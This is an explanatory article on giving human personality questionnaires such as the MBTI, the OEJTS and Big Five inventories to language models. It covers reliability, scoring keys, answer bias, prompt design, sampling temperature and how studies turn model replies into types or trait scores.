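# Giving human personality tests to language models: what the results can and cannot show

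## What a personality questionnaire measures in people, and what changes when a model answers

A personality inventory is a questionnaire for estimating a person's lasting habits of thought, feeling and behaviour. The best-known one, the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), sorts people into 16 types, each with a four-letter label such as INTJ. Academic psychologists mostly prefer Big Five inventories, which score everyone on five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Since 2022 researchers have given both kinds of questionnaire to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and reported a type or a set of trait scores, as they would for a person. They disagree about what those results mean. Some of the difficulty is specific to models, but the questionnaires add to it because their scores need a good deal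 of supporting evidence even when a person answers.

### From items to a score

An inventory consists of items, usually short statements such as "I feel comfortable around people", and an answer scale, often from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Several items measure each trait. Agreeing with a forward-keyed item raises the trait score, and agreeing with a reverse-keyed item ("I keep to myself at parties") lowers it. Before adding up the answers, the scorer flips the reverse-keyed ones. On a five-point scale, this means subtracting the answer from 6, so a 2 becomes a 4.

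Suppose an extraversion scale has five items keyed in each direction, all answered from 1 to 5. A sociable person who answers 4 to the forward-keyed items and 2 to the reverse-keyed ones scores 20 + 20 = 40 out of 50, after the reverse-keyed answers are flipped. Someone who answers 4 to every item without reading scores 20 + 10 = 30, the midpoint of the scale. Balanced keying therefore keeps a habit of agreeing from being mistaken for extraversion, but telling the careless respondent from a moderately sociable one requires comparing the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers, because the total can be the same for both.

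Psychologists treat the answers as evidence about something they cannot observe directly. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, give a simple version of the usual model:

X = λW + ε

Here X stands for the answers, W for the hidden trait or traits, and λ for the factor loadings, which measure how strongly each trait affects the answer to each item. ε covers everything else that affects an answer, such as mood or a misread word. An inventory is useful to the extent that differences in X come from W rather than ε.

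Four terms describe how well an inventory does this:

- **Reliability** is the consistency of a score. If the people who score high on extraversion in March also score high in April, the scale has good retest reliability.
- **Internal consistency** is the agreement among items on the same scale. It is high if people who say they enjoy parties also tend to say they start conversations.
- **Validity** is the question of whether a score measures what its makers claim. A supposed extraversion scale that in fact picked out people with large vocabularies would be invalid, however steady its scores.
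- **Factor structure** is the pattern of which items rise and fall together across respondents. If "talkative" goes with "outgoing" while "tidy" varies independently of both, psychologists infer two traits and not one.

The usual statistic for internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of k items,

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

When the items are unrelated, the variance of the total score equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. The more the items rise and fall together, the further the variance of the total exceeds that sum, and the closer alpha gets to 1. The Myers-Briggs Company, which publishes the MBTI, gives .70 as the conventional minimum and reports values of .87 to .89 for the test's four scales in a worldwide sample of 16,773 people.

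### Sixteen types and five traits

Katharine Cook Briggs and Isabel Briggs Myers, neither of them a psychologist, developed the MBTI from Carl Jung's theory of psychological types and had a first version in 1943. In Jung's theory, people fall into categories that differ in kind. The Myers-Briggs Company compares a preference for Thinking or Feeling to being right- or left-handed, because everyone uses both hands but one comes more naturally. Four such pairs give 16 types. The Big Five grew out of lists of words that people use to describe one another. Researchers used factor analysis to find which words went together and treated each resulting trait as a quantity, like height, that a person has more or less of.

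The MBTI and the Big Five overlap a good deal. The table below matches each MBTI pair with its closest Big Five trait and gives their correlation, taken from a meta-analysis by Arneson that The Myers-Briggs Company reproduces. The meta-analysis combines seven studies with 2,243 people in total, and Arneson adjusted the correlations upwards to allow for unreliable measurement.

| MBTI pair | What the pair concerns | Closest Big Five trait | Size of correlation |
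|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion (E) – Introversion (I) | Where a person gets energy | Extraversion, towards E | .79 |
| Sensing (S) – Intuition (N) | What information a person trusts | Openness, towards N | .65 |
| Thinking (T) – Feeling (F) | How a person makes decisions | Agreeableness, towards F | .42 |
| Judging (J) – Perceiving (P) | How much structure a person likes | Conscientiousness, towards J | .53 |

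Neuroticism, the tendency to anxiety and low mood, has no counterpart in the MBTI.

In *Reinterpreting the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator from the perspective of the five-factor model* (1989), McCrae and Costa compared MBTI results from 267 men and 201 women with Big Five ratings by the same people and by their peers. They found four fairly independent dimensions, each capturing aspects of one Big Five trait, but no support for distinct types. They concluded that either Jung's theory was wrong or the MBTI represented it badly, and that the Big Five offered a better way to interpret MBTI scores. On that reading, a four-letter type is roughly four Big Five scores, each rounded to one of two values.

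The rounding matters because most people score near the middle. According to Preacher and Rucker (2002), cutting a continuous score in two reduces statistical power and reliability, and gives the false impression that the resulting groups exist in nature. The loss of reliability is visible in the MBTI, where only about half of the people who retake the test get the same four letters, even though the scores behind the letters are fairly stable. The Myers-Briggs Company reports correlations of .81 to .86 between first and second scores among 1,721 people who retook the test within 15 weeks. Those figures are similar to the ones for Big Five inventories. *Psychometric Evaluation of Chinese-Language 44-Item and 10-Item Big Five Personality Inventories* gives .80 to .90 as the usual three-month range for one English-language inventory, and found .69 to .77 for a Chinese version over five to six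 weeks.

There is no contradiction here. If scores follow a bell curve and the cut falls at the median, two sittings that correlate at r put a person on the same side of the cut with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

For r = .83, the probability that a letter stays the same is 81 percent. If the four letters change independently, all of them stay the same with probability .81 to the fourth power, or about 43 percent, not far below the half that the publisher observes. The Myers-Briggs Company points out, fairly, that half is eight times the chance rate of 1 in 16, that about 90 percent of people keep at least three letters, and that the letter that changes is usually the one on which the person had the least clear preference. For any respondent, human or not, the type can therefore change after a tiny change in the answers or stay the same after a large one.

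Few independent studies have checked these retest figures, even though the test is popular. *A 25-Year Review and Psychometric Synthesis of the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI)* (Erford, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covered 193 studies of one edition of the MBTI. It found good internal consistency (.845 to .921), but the only source in its sample that covered retest reliability or factor structure was the test's own manual. The Myers & Briggs Foundation, which summarised the review, says the review missed several retest studies from the early 2000s.

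Researchers have to test separately whether a score predicts anything in a person's life. In *How accurate are popular personality test frameworks at predicting life outcomes?*, Ferretti, Greenberg and Nnaemeka (2024) gave 559 paid American participants a Big Five test and an MBTI-style test, then asked about 37 outcomes such as life satisfaction, exercise and number of close friends. They measured accuracy on participants held out from the fitting, using R, roughly the correlation between predicted and reported outcomes. The Big Five averaged .23, the MBTI-style test averaged .15 with continuous scores and .11 with scores reduced to letters, and astrological sun signs predicted nothing. Dropping neuroticism lowered the Big Five to .18, so the MBTI-style test's lack of that trait explains part of the gap, and reducing scores to letters explains another part.

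The Myers-Briggs Company objected that the researchers had written their own test and that the MBTI is not meant to predict life outcomes. The first objection is a good reason not to treat .11 as a result for the MBTI itself, which is proprietary. It weakens the comparison between letters and continuous scores less, since both came from the same people's answers to the same items. Even the five trait scores, which predicted best, accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in an outcome on average.

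The MBTI is popular in workplaces and education, but *The Prevalence of Pseudoscientific Ideas and Neuromyths Among Sports Coaches* describes it as "not widely endorsed by academic researchers in the field". Its publisher warns against using it to select job candidates, partly because test-takers can see what the items measure. Anyone who reads up on the test can get whichever type they like, and it has no built-in check for dishonest answers.

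### What a model does with an item

A person who reads "I feel comfortable around people" can judge the statement by recalling years spent with others. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next in a text. After an item and the instruction to answer from 1 to 5, it might give "4" a probability of .5 and "3" a probability of .3, with the rest spread over other tokens. The software running the model then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. Only the chosen token is published as the answer, so readers may not see that another answer was almost as probable.

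Two stages of training shape those probabilities. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by many different writers, and it could continue a questionnaire in the manner of any of them. In post-training, developers turn this text predictor into an assistant by training it on examples of helpful, polite conversation and reinforcing the kinds of reply they want. When a chatbot agrees that it is considerate, it answers as the character its developers trained it to play.

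The training text also contains a great deal about the tests themselves, including items, scoring guides, descriptions of each type, and forum posts in which people compare their results. A person who wants to fake an MBTI type has to look up the test first, but a model may already have learned which answers belong together, without anyone intending it to fake anything. It can then use those associations when it answers an item. Many items are also about parties, chores or sleepless nights, which a chatbot has never experienced.

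When a test moves from one group to another, say from American to German adults, respondents with the same level of the trait must have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues write it as F(x | w, v) = F(x | w), which means that once we know the trait level w, the group v adds no information about the answers x. They point out that the definition only covers respondents who have the trait. Researchers can safely assume this for two groups of people, but whether a language model has the trait is much of what they are trying to find out.

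### Who is the respondent?

When a person fills in a questionnaire, it is clear who answered. When a model does, "the model" could mean the weights, which are the fixed set of numbers that training produced and that all users' conversations share. It could also mean a single conversation, in which earlier messages affect later answers, or a character, either the default assistant or one assigned by a persona prompt, such as a shy librarian. A headline that gives a model's personality type usually refers to the weights, but the answers came from the assistant character in one or more conversations.

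Sühr and colleagues point out that one can treat GPT-4 as a single individual whose answers vary a little, or treat its probabilities as a population from which each run draws a new individual. Researchers have done both. The choice matters because alpha and factor structure describe differences between respondents. If a model completes the same form a hundred times under the same prompt, the forms differ only by random draws, so an alpha calculated from them does not mean what it would for a hundred people. Persona prompts create more variation, but the statistics then describe the personas. Sühr and colleagues also note that it is unclear how answering in character affects a test's validity, even when people do it.

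### Four claims that a score might support

At a minimum, a published score implies that the model answers repeatably, so another researcher who asks again will get about the same result. This is worth knowing, but it doesn't show that the model has a personality, because a program without one would be perfectly repeatable if it printed 4 after every item.

For a score to measure a trait, the answers must depend on the content of the items, reversing when an item is reversed, and answers to items on the same trait must vary together as they do in people. Getting the same score repeatedly does not show this, because a model with a fixed habit of agreeing would also score consistently.

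Even a well-measured trait would not show how a model behaves. A novelist could fill in an inventory as a timid character, and the answers might be consistent, but they would not reveal how the novelist handles an argument. A model's answers are also self-report, and they describe a character in a questionnaire. Researchers can learn whether a model that scores high on agreeableness gives way more readily in a negotiation only by running the negotiation.

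Even if a model's score predicts its behaviour, the score might not reflect anything the model represents about itself. For example, a prompt that describes a cheerful assistant can raise the extraversion score and make the replies chattier, and the two will then correlate because the prompt causes both. To connect the score to something inside the model, researchers have to find a pattern that tracks the score in the model's activations, the numbers it computes layer by layer as it processes text. They then have to check that altering the pattern changes both the answers and the behaviour. Even that may not show that the model represents itself as extraverted, because a model trained on many descriptions of extraverts very probably represents what extraversion is, whether or not it applies the concept to itself.

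## From answers to a four-letter type: scoring keys, and what researchers do when the key is closed

Turning sixty answers into four letters requires a scoring key, which assigns each item to a scale, gives it a direction and a weight, and sets the cutoff between one letter and the other. People who take the MBTI don't need the key because the publisher scores their answers. Researchers who test a model need it to work out which answers produced the letters, and what type the model would get if it ignored the questions and chose the same option every time. The MBTI's official key is not public, and most of the studies that report "MBTI types" for models used a different test, a different key, or both.

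### Who owns the tests

The Myers & Briggs Foundation holds the MBTI trademark, and The Myers-Briggs Company publishes the test and sells it to trained practitioners and directly to individuals online. La Cava, Costa and Tagarelli (2024), in *Open Models, Closed Minds?*, put the price at about $60 per assessment. They used a free website for their experiments on ten models, which needed about 20,000 assessments and would have cost about $1.2 million with the official test.

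The Myers-Briggs Company publishes statistics that help a reader judge the quality of the test but don't let anyone score a form. Its *MBTI Step II European Data Supplement* gives the averages and correlations of the test's narrower "facet" scales in each European language version, and reports that most averages lie close to the midpoint, leaning towards E, S, T and J. The long-standing American version, Form M, has 93 questions with two options each. The publisher's computer scoring uses item response theory, which gives more weight to questions that separate the two preferences more sharply, so someone who had all 93 questions and knew which preference each answer indicated could only approximate the official result by counting answers.

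Researchers who study people have the same problem. Ferretti and colleagues wrote their own MBTI-style test because they could not examine the official one, and Clearer Thinking, the organisation behind their study, warned readers that the two tests would give different results.

16Personalities, the free site that La Cava and colleagues chose, reports the same four letters, but it is a separate test made by a different company, NERIS Analytics. The company says on its site that it borrowed the letters for convenience and modelled its scales on the Big Five, not on Jung's theory. *When Personality Meets Quantization* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists all 60 items and the scale each belongs to. Respondents rate each statement on a seven-point scale from "Agree" to "Disagree", whereas the MBTI makes them pick one of two options. Eleven of the items belong to a fifth scale, Assertive–Turbulent,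 that the MBTI doesn't have. They ask about insecurity, worry and changeable moods, roughly what Big Five inventories score as neuroticism. The site gives respondents a percentage on each scale, but no key showing the direction and weight of each item.

### Tests with public keys

Big Five inventories also come in closed and open versions. McCrae and Costa, who reinterpreted the MBTI in terms of the five traits, wrote the best-known closed ones, the NEO inventories. A commercial publisher, PAR, sells them with their manuals and scoring materials. The main open alternative is the International Personality Item Pool, a public-domain collection of more than 3,000 items that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg started in the 1990s. Its website lists the items of each scale with a plus or minus to show the direction of scoring, and anyone may use them without permission. Some of its scales closely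 imitate the NEO scales, so a researcher can get something like a NEO score and see every step of the scoring.

The nearest equivalent for the four letters is the Open Extended Jungian Type Scales (OEJTS), a 32-item test. TuCareers, a careers site that runs its own version, credits it to Eric Jorgenson (2014) and calls it open source. Another working copy, Morningstar Developments' *Open Extended Jungian Type Scales*, describes the test as an alternative to the MBTI.

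An open key may well be in a model's training text, which is a drawback for research on models. Closing the key offers limited protection, because a model, like a person, can guess from the wording which way most items are scored.

### One scale, scored by hand

Each OEJTS item is a pair of opposite descriptions with the numbers 1 to 5 between them. An answer of 1 means that the left-hand description fits completely, 5 means that the right-hand one does, and 3 is in the middle. The key consists of four sums, in which Q3 stands for the answer to item 3:

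IE = 30 − Q3 − Q7 − Q11 + Q15 − Q19 + Q23 + Q27 − Q31

SN = 12 + Q4 + Q8 + Q12 + Q16 + Q20 − Q24 − Q28 + Q32

FT = 30 − Q2 + Q6 + Q10 − Q14 − Q18 + Q22 − Q26 − Q30

JP = 18 + Q1 + Q5 − Q9 + Q13 − Q17 + Q21 − Q25 + Q29

Each score ranges from 8 to 40, with a midpoint of 24. A score above 24 gives the second letter in the scale's name (E, N, T or P), and a score of 24 or less gives the first (I, S, F or J). The constants come from the reverse-keyed items, whose answers are subtracted from 6. The IE scale has five of these items, so its constant is 30.

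Here is the IE scale for an imaginary respondent who is neither very outgoing nor very withdrawn.

| Item | 1 means | 5 means | Answer | Effect on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | bored by time alone | needs time alone | 2 | −2 |
| 7 | energetic | mellow | 2 | −2 |
| 11 | works best in groups | works best alone | 4 | −4 |
| 15 | worn out by parties | fired up by parties | 3 | +3 |
| 19 | talks more | listens more | 4 | −4 |
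| 23 | stays at home | goes out on the town | 4 | +4 |
| 27 | finds it hard to yell loudly | yells easily | 2 | +2 |
| 31 | likes performing | avoids public speaking | 2 | −2 |

The effects add up to −5, so the score is 30 − 5 = 25, and the respondent is an extravert. If the same person feels slightly less energetic and answers 3 to item 7, the score falls to 24 and the letter becomes I. The score has moved one point on a scale that spans 32, but a report of the type alone would not show how small the change was.

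The key also lets us calculate the scores of a respondent who gives the same number, c, to every item. The IE scale adds three items to a constant of 30 and subtracts five, so the score is 30 + 3c − 5c, or 30 − 2c. The other scores are 12 + 4c for SN, 30 − 2c for FT and 18 + 2c for JP.

| Answer to every item | IE | SN | FT | JP | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 16 | 28 | 20 | ESTJ |
| 2 | 26 | 20 | 26 | 22 | ESTJ |
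| 3 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | ISFJ |
| 4 | 22 | 28 | 22 | 26 | INFP |
| 5 | 20 | 32 | 20 | 28 | INFP |

On the OEJTS, a program that answers 5 to all 32 items is typed as INFP, and one that answers 1 to all of them is typed as ESTJ, though neither program's answers depend on the questions. If each scale had four items keyed in each direction, a program that gave the same answer to every item would score exactly 24 on every scale. It would still be typed as ISFJ, because the OEJTS has no "no preference" result and ties go to I, S, F and J.

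This calculation takes a few minutes with an open key and gives the researcher a baseline. If a model comes out as INFP on the OEJTS, the first thing to check is whether it simply favoured the high numbers. Experiments are needed to find out how far models do this, but the experimenter has to know the key to recognise it.

### Sending the answers to a website

When a scoring key is closed, the easiest option is to have its owner score the answers. Rao, Leung and Miao (2023) had ChatGPT answer MBTI questions about people, with the answer options in random order, to see whether it could assess human personalities. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of research software, lists code that appears to belong to that project. One script saves the model's answers, and a second submits them automatically to 16Personalities and collects the result. In the example output, 16Personalities types the subject "Men"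 as ENFJ-T (the final T stands for Turbulent). The F is based on a score of 52 percent Feeling to 48 percent Thinking.

This gives the researcher five percentages and a label, but doesn't show how much each answer contributed. If the model agreed that it likes to-do lists and also that it struggles with deadlines, the two answers may largely cancel out in the Judging score. The researcher can see the contradiction only by reading the raw answers and knowing that those two items indicate opposite ends of the scale.

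Replication also depends on the company. If it changes a weight or a cutoff, the same sixty answers may produce a different type next year, and if it rewrites the questions, the old answers can no longer be scored. A researcher could recover much of the key by submitting a completed form, then resubmitting it with one answer changed, for each of the sixty items. Because the site rounds its percentages, small weights would be hard to estimate, but the direction in which most items are scored should become clear.

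La Cava and colleagues used the 60 questions from 16Personalities and write that they evaluated the answers "according to the 16Personalities reference". They also attribute their average scores on each pair of letters to the platform, so the site presumably did the scoring. In their description of the method, they do not explain how some 20,000 completed forms reached the site. They also define a set of eight answer options there but name only seven. The "eight" is probably a slip, since the full prompt in their appendix also has seven options, but anyone repeating the study would have to guess.

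*ChatGPT an ENFJ, Bard an ISTJ* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also links to 16Personalities, which suggests that the researchers used the site's questionnaire. The link doesn't show whether the site or the researchers' own code turned the answers into letters. The current version of the paper, retitled *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023), instead tests each model under 2,500 settings with the Big Five Inventory, a 44-item questionnaire with a published key. Readers who look up the widely quoted claim about ChatGPT's type will therefore find a study of a different test.

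### Rebuilding the key

Fu and colleagues took the same 60 questions from La Cava and colleagues and scored the answers themselves. An appendix gives their rule. "Agree" counts +3, "Generally Agree" +2, "Partially Agree" +1 and "Neither Agree nor Disagree" 0, and the three degrees of disagreement count −1, −2 and −3. For each pair of letters d, the score is

S = Σ yᵢ s(oᵢ)

where the sum runs over the items that belong to the pair, s(oᵢ) is the number for the option chosen on item i, and yᵢ is +1 or −1 according to the direction of the item. A positive total gives E, N, F or J, a negative total gives I, S, T or P, and a total of zero is a tie.

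This is much better than a bare label because a reader can follow the arithmetic, but two gaps remain. The list shows which pair each item belongs to but not the item's direction, so yᵢ is missing for every item. The rule also assigns all 60 questions to the four pairs, but the list puts 11 of them on the Assertive–Turbulent scale, which the rule leaves out. There is also no reason to assume that 16Personalities weights all items equally, as this rule does. A model near a cutoff could get one letter from the website and the other from the formula.

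For most items the wording gives the direction away. "You regularly make new friends" must count towards E, and "You avoid making phone calls" towards I. Keyed in this way, the items are not balanced:

| Pair | Items towards the first letter | Items towards the second letter | Score for "Agree" to every item |
|---|---|---|---|
| E–I | 7 | 5 | +6, so E |
| N–S | 7 | 5 | +6, so N |
| F–T | 8 | 5 | +9, so F |
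| J–P | 7 | 5 | +6, so J |

A respondent who agrees with everything is scored as an ENFJ, and one who disagrees with everything as an ISTP. Sixty answers of "Partially Agree" also give ENFJ, with smaller totals. The scoring direction of a few items is open to dispute. For example, being intrigued by controversial things is not obviously a sign of Intuition. On three of the four scales, a margin of only two items decides the letter for these uniform respondents, so reversing one item that counts toward that letter would produce a tie.

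ENFJ is also the type that Fu and colleagues assigned most often, but their models did not necessarily agree with every item. Some came out as ENTJ, which no constant answer can produce under this keying. Fu and colleagues suggest another plausible explanation, that post-training gives assistants a warm and supportive manner. We cannot tell from the four letters which explanation is right, because an agreeable assistant and a yes-sayer would get the same type. We could tell from the answers to the reverse-keyed items, because a warm, organised character should reject "You often have a hard time understanding other people's feelings" and "You struggle with deadlines", while a yes-sayer would accept both.

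### Using a key that circulates online

Pan and Zeng (2023), in *Do LLMs Possess a Personality?*, used 93 questions with two options each, matching Form M of the MBTI in number and format. For the scoring rule, however, they cite xpersonalitytest.com, a third-party website, rather than the publisher. They counted the answers for each of the eight letters and chose the letter with the larger count in each pair. Their paper does not print the key, but they have released code.

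The counts in Pan and Zeng's tables still give some information about the key. Whenever a model answered all the questions, the eight counts add up to 93, one for each question. The E and I counts always total 21, and the J and P counts always total 22. When ChatGPT answered normally, S and N totalled 27 and T and F totalled 23, but when it played a role, both pairs totalled 25. A question that sets S against N adds one to that pair's total whichever way the model answers, so such questions can't explain the shift. The simplest explanation is that at least two questions set an S or N option against a T or F option. The key's designers may have intended this, or it may be a mistake in a much-copied version, but it does not fit the usual account of the MBTI as four separate choices. The GPT-4 row adds up to only 80 because Pan and Zeng left out the questions that the model declined to answer,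 so its type is based on fewer questions than the other models' types.

The same tables contain a real example of letters that depend on the cutoff. Bloom, an open model, scored 14 to 12 for S over N and 12 to 10 for J over P, which made it an ISTJ. After Pan and Zeng added a few example questions with answers to the prompt, one answer changed on each scale, leaving ties of 13 to 13 and 11 to 11. The reported type became INTP because ties in their tables always go to N, F and P. The OEJTS convention sends ties to S, F and J, so under it Bloom would have remained an ISTJ. Under the rule that Fu and colleagues use, it would have had two letters and two blanks.

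### Choosing an open test instead

Heston and Gillette (2025) avoided the problem by giving chatbots the OEJTS. Huang and colleagues did something similar when they moved from MBTI types to the Big Five Inventory. This approach has fewer hidden steps than the others. A reader with the raw answers can recompute every score, compare the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, and work out what score a chatbot would get by giving every item the same answer. The result can still be reproduced if the websites that host the test disappear.

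Results from the OEJTS cannot be compared directly with results from the MBTI. The two tests ask different questions and may draw the line between I and E in different places. This matters little for research on models, since hardly any of the other studies used the official test either. It matters more when a paper or news story compares a model's type with figures for how common each type is among people, because those figures usually come from the MBTI.

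### Letting a model decide

Some researchers do without a questionnaire. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) uses four open-ended prompts, one for each pair of letters. A second model, such as Claude 3 Opus, reads each reply and picks a letter using a written rubric. A wordy, conversational reply full of analogies counts as E, and a dense, precise one counts as I. A chronological list of facts counts as S, and an account of what the events meant counts as N. When the prompt asks for a plan, a day-by-day itinerary counts as J and a list of suggestions as P.

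This approach has the advantage of examining what a model does rather than what it reports about itself, but it changes what the letters mean. In Jung's theory and in the MBTI, extraversion concerns where a person gets energy. Here it depends largely on the style and length of replies, so an instruction to keep replies short could change an E to an I. The rubric for the T–F pair concerns a moral choice and treats a refusal to give a simple answer as a possible sign of Feeling. A model trained to be cautious about life-and-death questions might be classified as F for that reason.

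Each letter also depends on a single reply, so researchers cannot average over several answers, compare reverse-keyed items or calculate internal consistency. The second model replaces the scoring key, and nobody can write down its rules in full. If its developer retires it, a later researcher can apply the same rubric with another model but has no guarantee of getting the same letters unless someone has checked how often the two models agree on the same replies.

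The shortest route is to ask a chatbot for its type, but none of the studies above relies on this, and with good reason. La Cava and colleagues first checked what their ten models knew about the test by having them describe all 16 types and measuring how close in meaning the descriptions were to reference texts. The average similarity ranged from .50 to .62, where identical texts score 1. The descriptions shared little wording with the reference texts, but La Cava and colleagues concluded that every model had grasped the basic traits. A model that knows this much can name a type and defend the choice convincingly without having applied the description to itself item by item, and there are then no item answers for anyone to rescore.

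### Comparing types across studies

Because studies turn answers into a type in different ways, two that report the same four letters may have measured different things. A hypothetical model that always picks the first option listed would show how much the test itself contributes to the result.

| Study | Source of the questions | What turned answers into letters | Type for always choosing the first option |
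|---|---|---|---|
| La Cava and colleagues | 16Personalities | the site's own scoring, by their account | probably ENFJ, depending on hidden weights |
| Fu and colleagues | 16Personalities | a published sum with equal weights | ENFJ, if the wording gives the directions |
| Pan and Zeng | 93 two-option questions | a count, following a third-party site | the paper does not give enough to work it out |
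| Heston and Gillette | OEJTS | a test with a public key | ESTJ |
| *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* | four open-ended prompts | a second model with a rubric | there are no options to choose from |

The same habit of answering without regard to content produces an ENFJ in one study and an ESTJ in another, so when two papers disagree about a model's type, the difference may come from the scoring keys rather than the model. Agreement can also mislead when studies share a questionnaire. Fu and colleagues correctly describe their most common type as consistent with the result of La Cava and colleagues, but both groups used the same 60 statements, with the same imbalance between forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if it came from two unrelated questionnaires.

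Researchers can fix much of this without a closed key by publishing the exact wording of the items and the model's answer to each one on every run. Readers could then apply a different key, count contradictions between opposed items, or drop questions that make no sense for a chatbot, none of which they can do with only the four-letter type.

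## How the questions are put to a model and its answers are read

A model receives a personality test as text rather than as a form with boxes to tick, so researchers have to decide what the text contains, how much randomness to allow in the reply, and how to turn the reply into a number. Studies differ on all three, and the differences can change the score.

### One item as a model receives it

Here is a single Big Five item in a typical prompt, with invented wording:

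```
Below is a statement about you. Choose the option that
shows how accurate it is. Reply with the number only.

Statement: I like to go to parties.

1 = Very inaccurate
2 = Moderately inaccurate
3 = Neither accurate nor inaccurate
4 = Moderately accurate
5 = Very accurate

Answer:
```

A researcher could just as reasonably label the options A to E, list them in the opposite order, put the statement after them, or ask for a score from 1 to 5 without listing any options. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) uses five versions of each of four parts of the prompt, which makes 625 prompts for one item and one persona. The wordings of the item include "Is talkative" and "Is often chatting", and the labels include 1–5, A–E and I–V.

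Chatbots also accept a system message, a standing instruction that comes before the user's text. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, put the general rules for the test in this message, and the item and its options in the user's message. They sent every item as a separate request, which included no other items and none of the model's earlier answers. With 157 items, nine models, two languages and five repetitions, this took 14,130 requests for each version of the prompt, not counting any retries.

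Sending a whole questionnaire at once takes much less compute than sending each item separately. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (Fedorinina, Fattakhova et al., 2026) did this with 22 models and 11 questionnaires in Russian. But with this method, each answer becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next one. A model that has just agreed that it is talkative can keep its later answers consistent with that, and the items on a scale will agree with one another more than if the model had answered each one separately.

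### Temperature and repeated runs

Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At a temperature of 1, it draws tokens with the probabilities the model assigns. At a temperature T, it first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives "4" a probability of .5, "3" a probability of .3 and "5" a probability of .2, these become .66, .24 and .11 at T = 0.5. As T approaches 0, the model answers "4" almost every time.

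Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, set the temperature to 0.01. They reasoned that asking five or ten times at a higher temperature and keeping the most common answer would give the same result. That is roughly right if only the top answer matters, but a low temperature also hides how likely the other answers were. In the example above, five runs at a temperature near zero would give five 4s, while at a temperature of 1 the chance of getting five 4s is 3 percent.

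Shao and colleagues left the temperature at each provider's default and ran everything five times. Fedorinina and colleagues did three runs at each of several temperatures, but seven of their 22 models did not offer a temperature of 0, so they could not test all the models with the same settings.

### Reading the answer

*QSTN* (2025), a software framework for giving questionnaires to models, supports three ways of getting an answer. The most permissive lets the model write freely, then uses a program or a second model to classify the text. This keeps hedges and refusals visible, but someone has to decide whether an answer such as "it depends on the party" counts as a 3 on the rating scale.

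Researchers can instead restrict the reply. One template in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) lists six phrases, from "Very much like me" to "Not like me at all", and any other words are invalid. Fedorinina and colleagues required the answers in JSON, a format that programs can read easily. Such instructions can fail, and most of the missing responses in their study came from DeepSeek-R1, which usually attempted the questionnaire but seems to have produced output that their program could not read. Software can also block every token except the permitted answers, which prevents formatting errors but also stops the model from declining to answer.

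The third way is to skip the written reply and look at the probabilities of the option tokens. Pan and Zeng did this with their 93 two-option questions. Their algorithm gives the model a question and its options, then takes the logits, the raw scores that the model assigns to every token that could come next. It keeps only the logits for "A" and "B", which we can call a and b, and converts them into probabilities:

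P(A) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If the logit for A is 2 and the logit for B is 1, the probability of A is .73, and the algorithm records A. Pan and Zeng mark the conversion from logits to probabilities as optional because the larger logit always gives the larger probability.

The algorithm ignores every token except the answer letters. Suppose the model is about to write "I'm an AI and don't have preferences", so it gives "I" a probability of .90, "A" .04 and "B" .02. The algorithm still records A, with a rescaled probability of .67. Because the algorithm cannot record a refusal, Pan and Zeng were presumably reading GPT-4's written replies when they excluded questions it refused to answer.

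Even a model that does answer may start with words such as "My answer is", in which case the first token is little evidence of its choice. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) describes a possible remedy, supplying those opening words and looking at the probabilities for the next token. Researchers may also be unable to see all the probabilities. When Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) surveyed 43 models for *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, OpenAI's interface showed them only the five most probable tokens, so they had to estimate the probability of any other option.

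On a five-point scale, researchers who have the probabilities must also choose whether to record the most probable option or the probability-weighted mean. *LMLPA* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Pellert and colleagues that used the weighted mean, with probabilities from a text classifier. The two methods can give quite different results, as these invented cases show.

| Case | P(1) | P(2) | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Top option | Weighted mean |
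|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided model | .30 | .25 | .05 | .05 | .35 | 5 | 2.90 |
| Model X | 0 | 0 | .49 | .51 | 0 | 4 | 3.51 |
| Model Y | 0 | 0 | .51 | .49 | 0 | 3 | 3.49 |

The top-option method scores the divided model as strongly agreeing, and the weighted mean puts it just below the midpoint. Models X and Y are nearly identical, but if they answered every item this way, the top-option method would put them a full point apart. The weighted mean avoids that, but it makes the divided model look neutral when most of its probability is near the two ends of the scale.

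### Items that do not apply

A chatbot does not go to parties, so "I like to go to parties" has no literal answer, and some models point this out. Gupta and colleagues wanted to include GPT-4 and Google's PaLM, but both refused to answer personality questionnaires. Refusals therefore affect which models get tested, as well as the scores of those that are tested. Base models, which have had no post-training, continued the questionnaire with more questions instead of answering it.

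One solution is to word the prompt so that the model gives a number. Fedorinina and colleagues began theirs with "You are a human taking a psychological questionnaire" and chose the wording that produced the fewest refusals and the most usable answers. They did not consider the scores when choosing, so they did not select for a particular personality. But a model told that it is human is describing an imagined person, and its score may differ from the one it would get as an assistant. A forced number can also be arbitrary. In an explanation that the researchers attribute to o4-mini, the model wrote that it had no real self on which to base preferences and had resorted to answering "1" every time. Such explanations may not describe how a model reached its answers, but the researchers could check this one against the answers.

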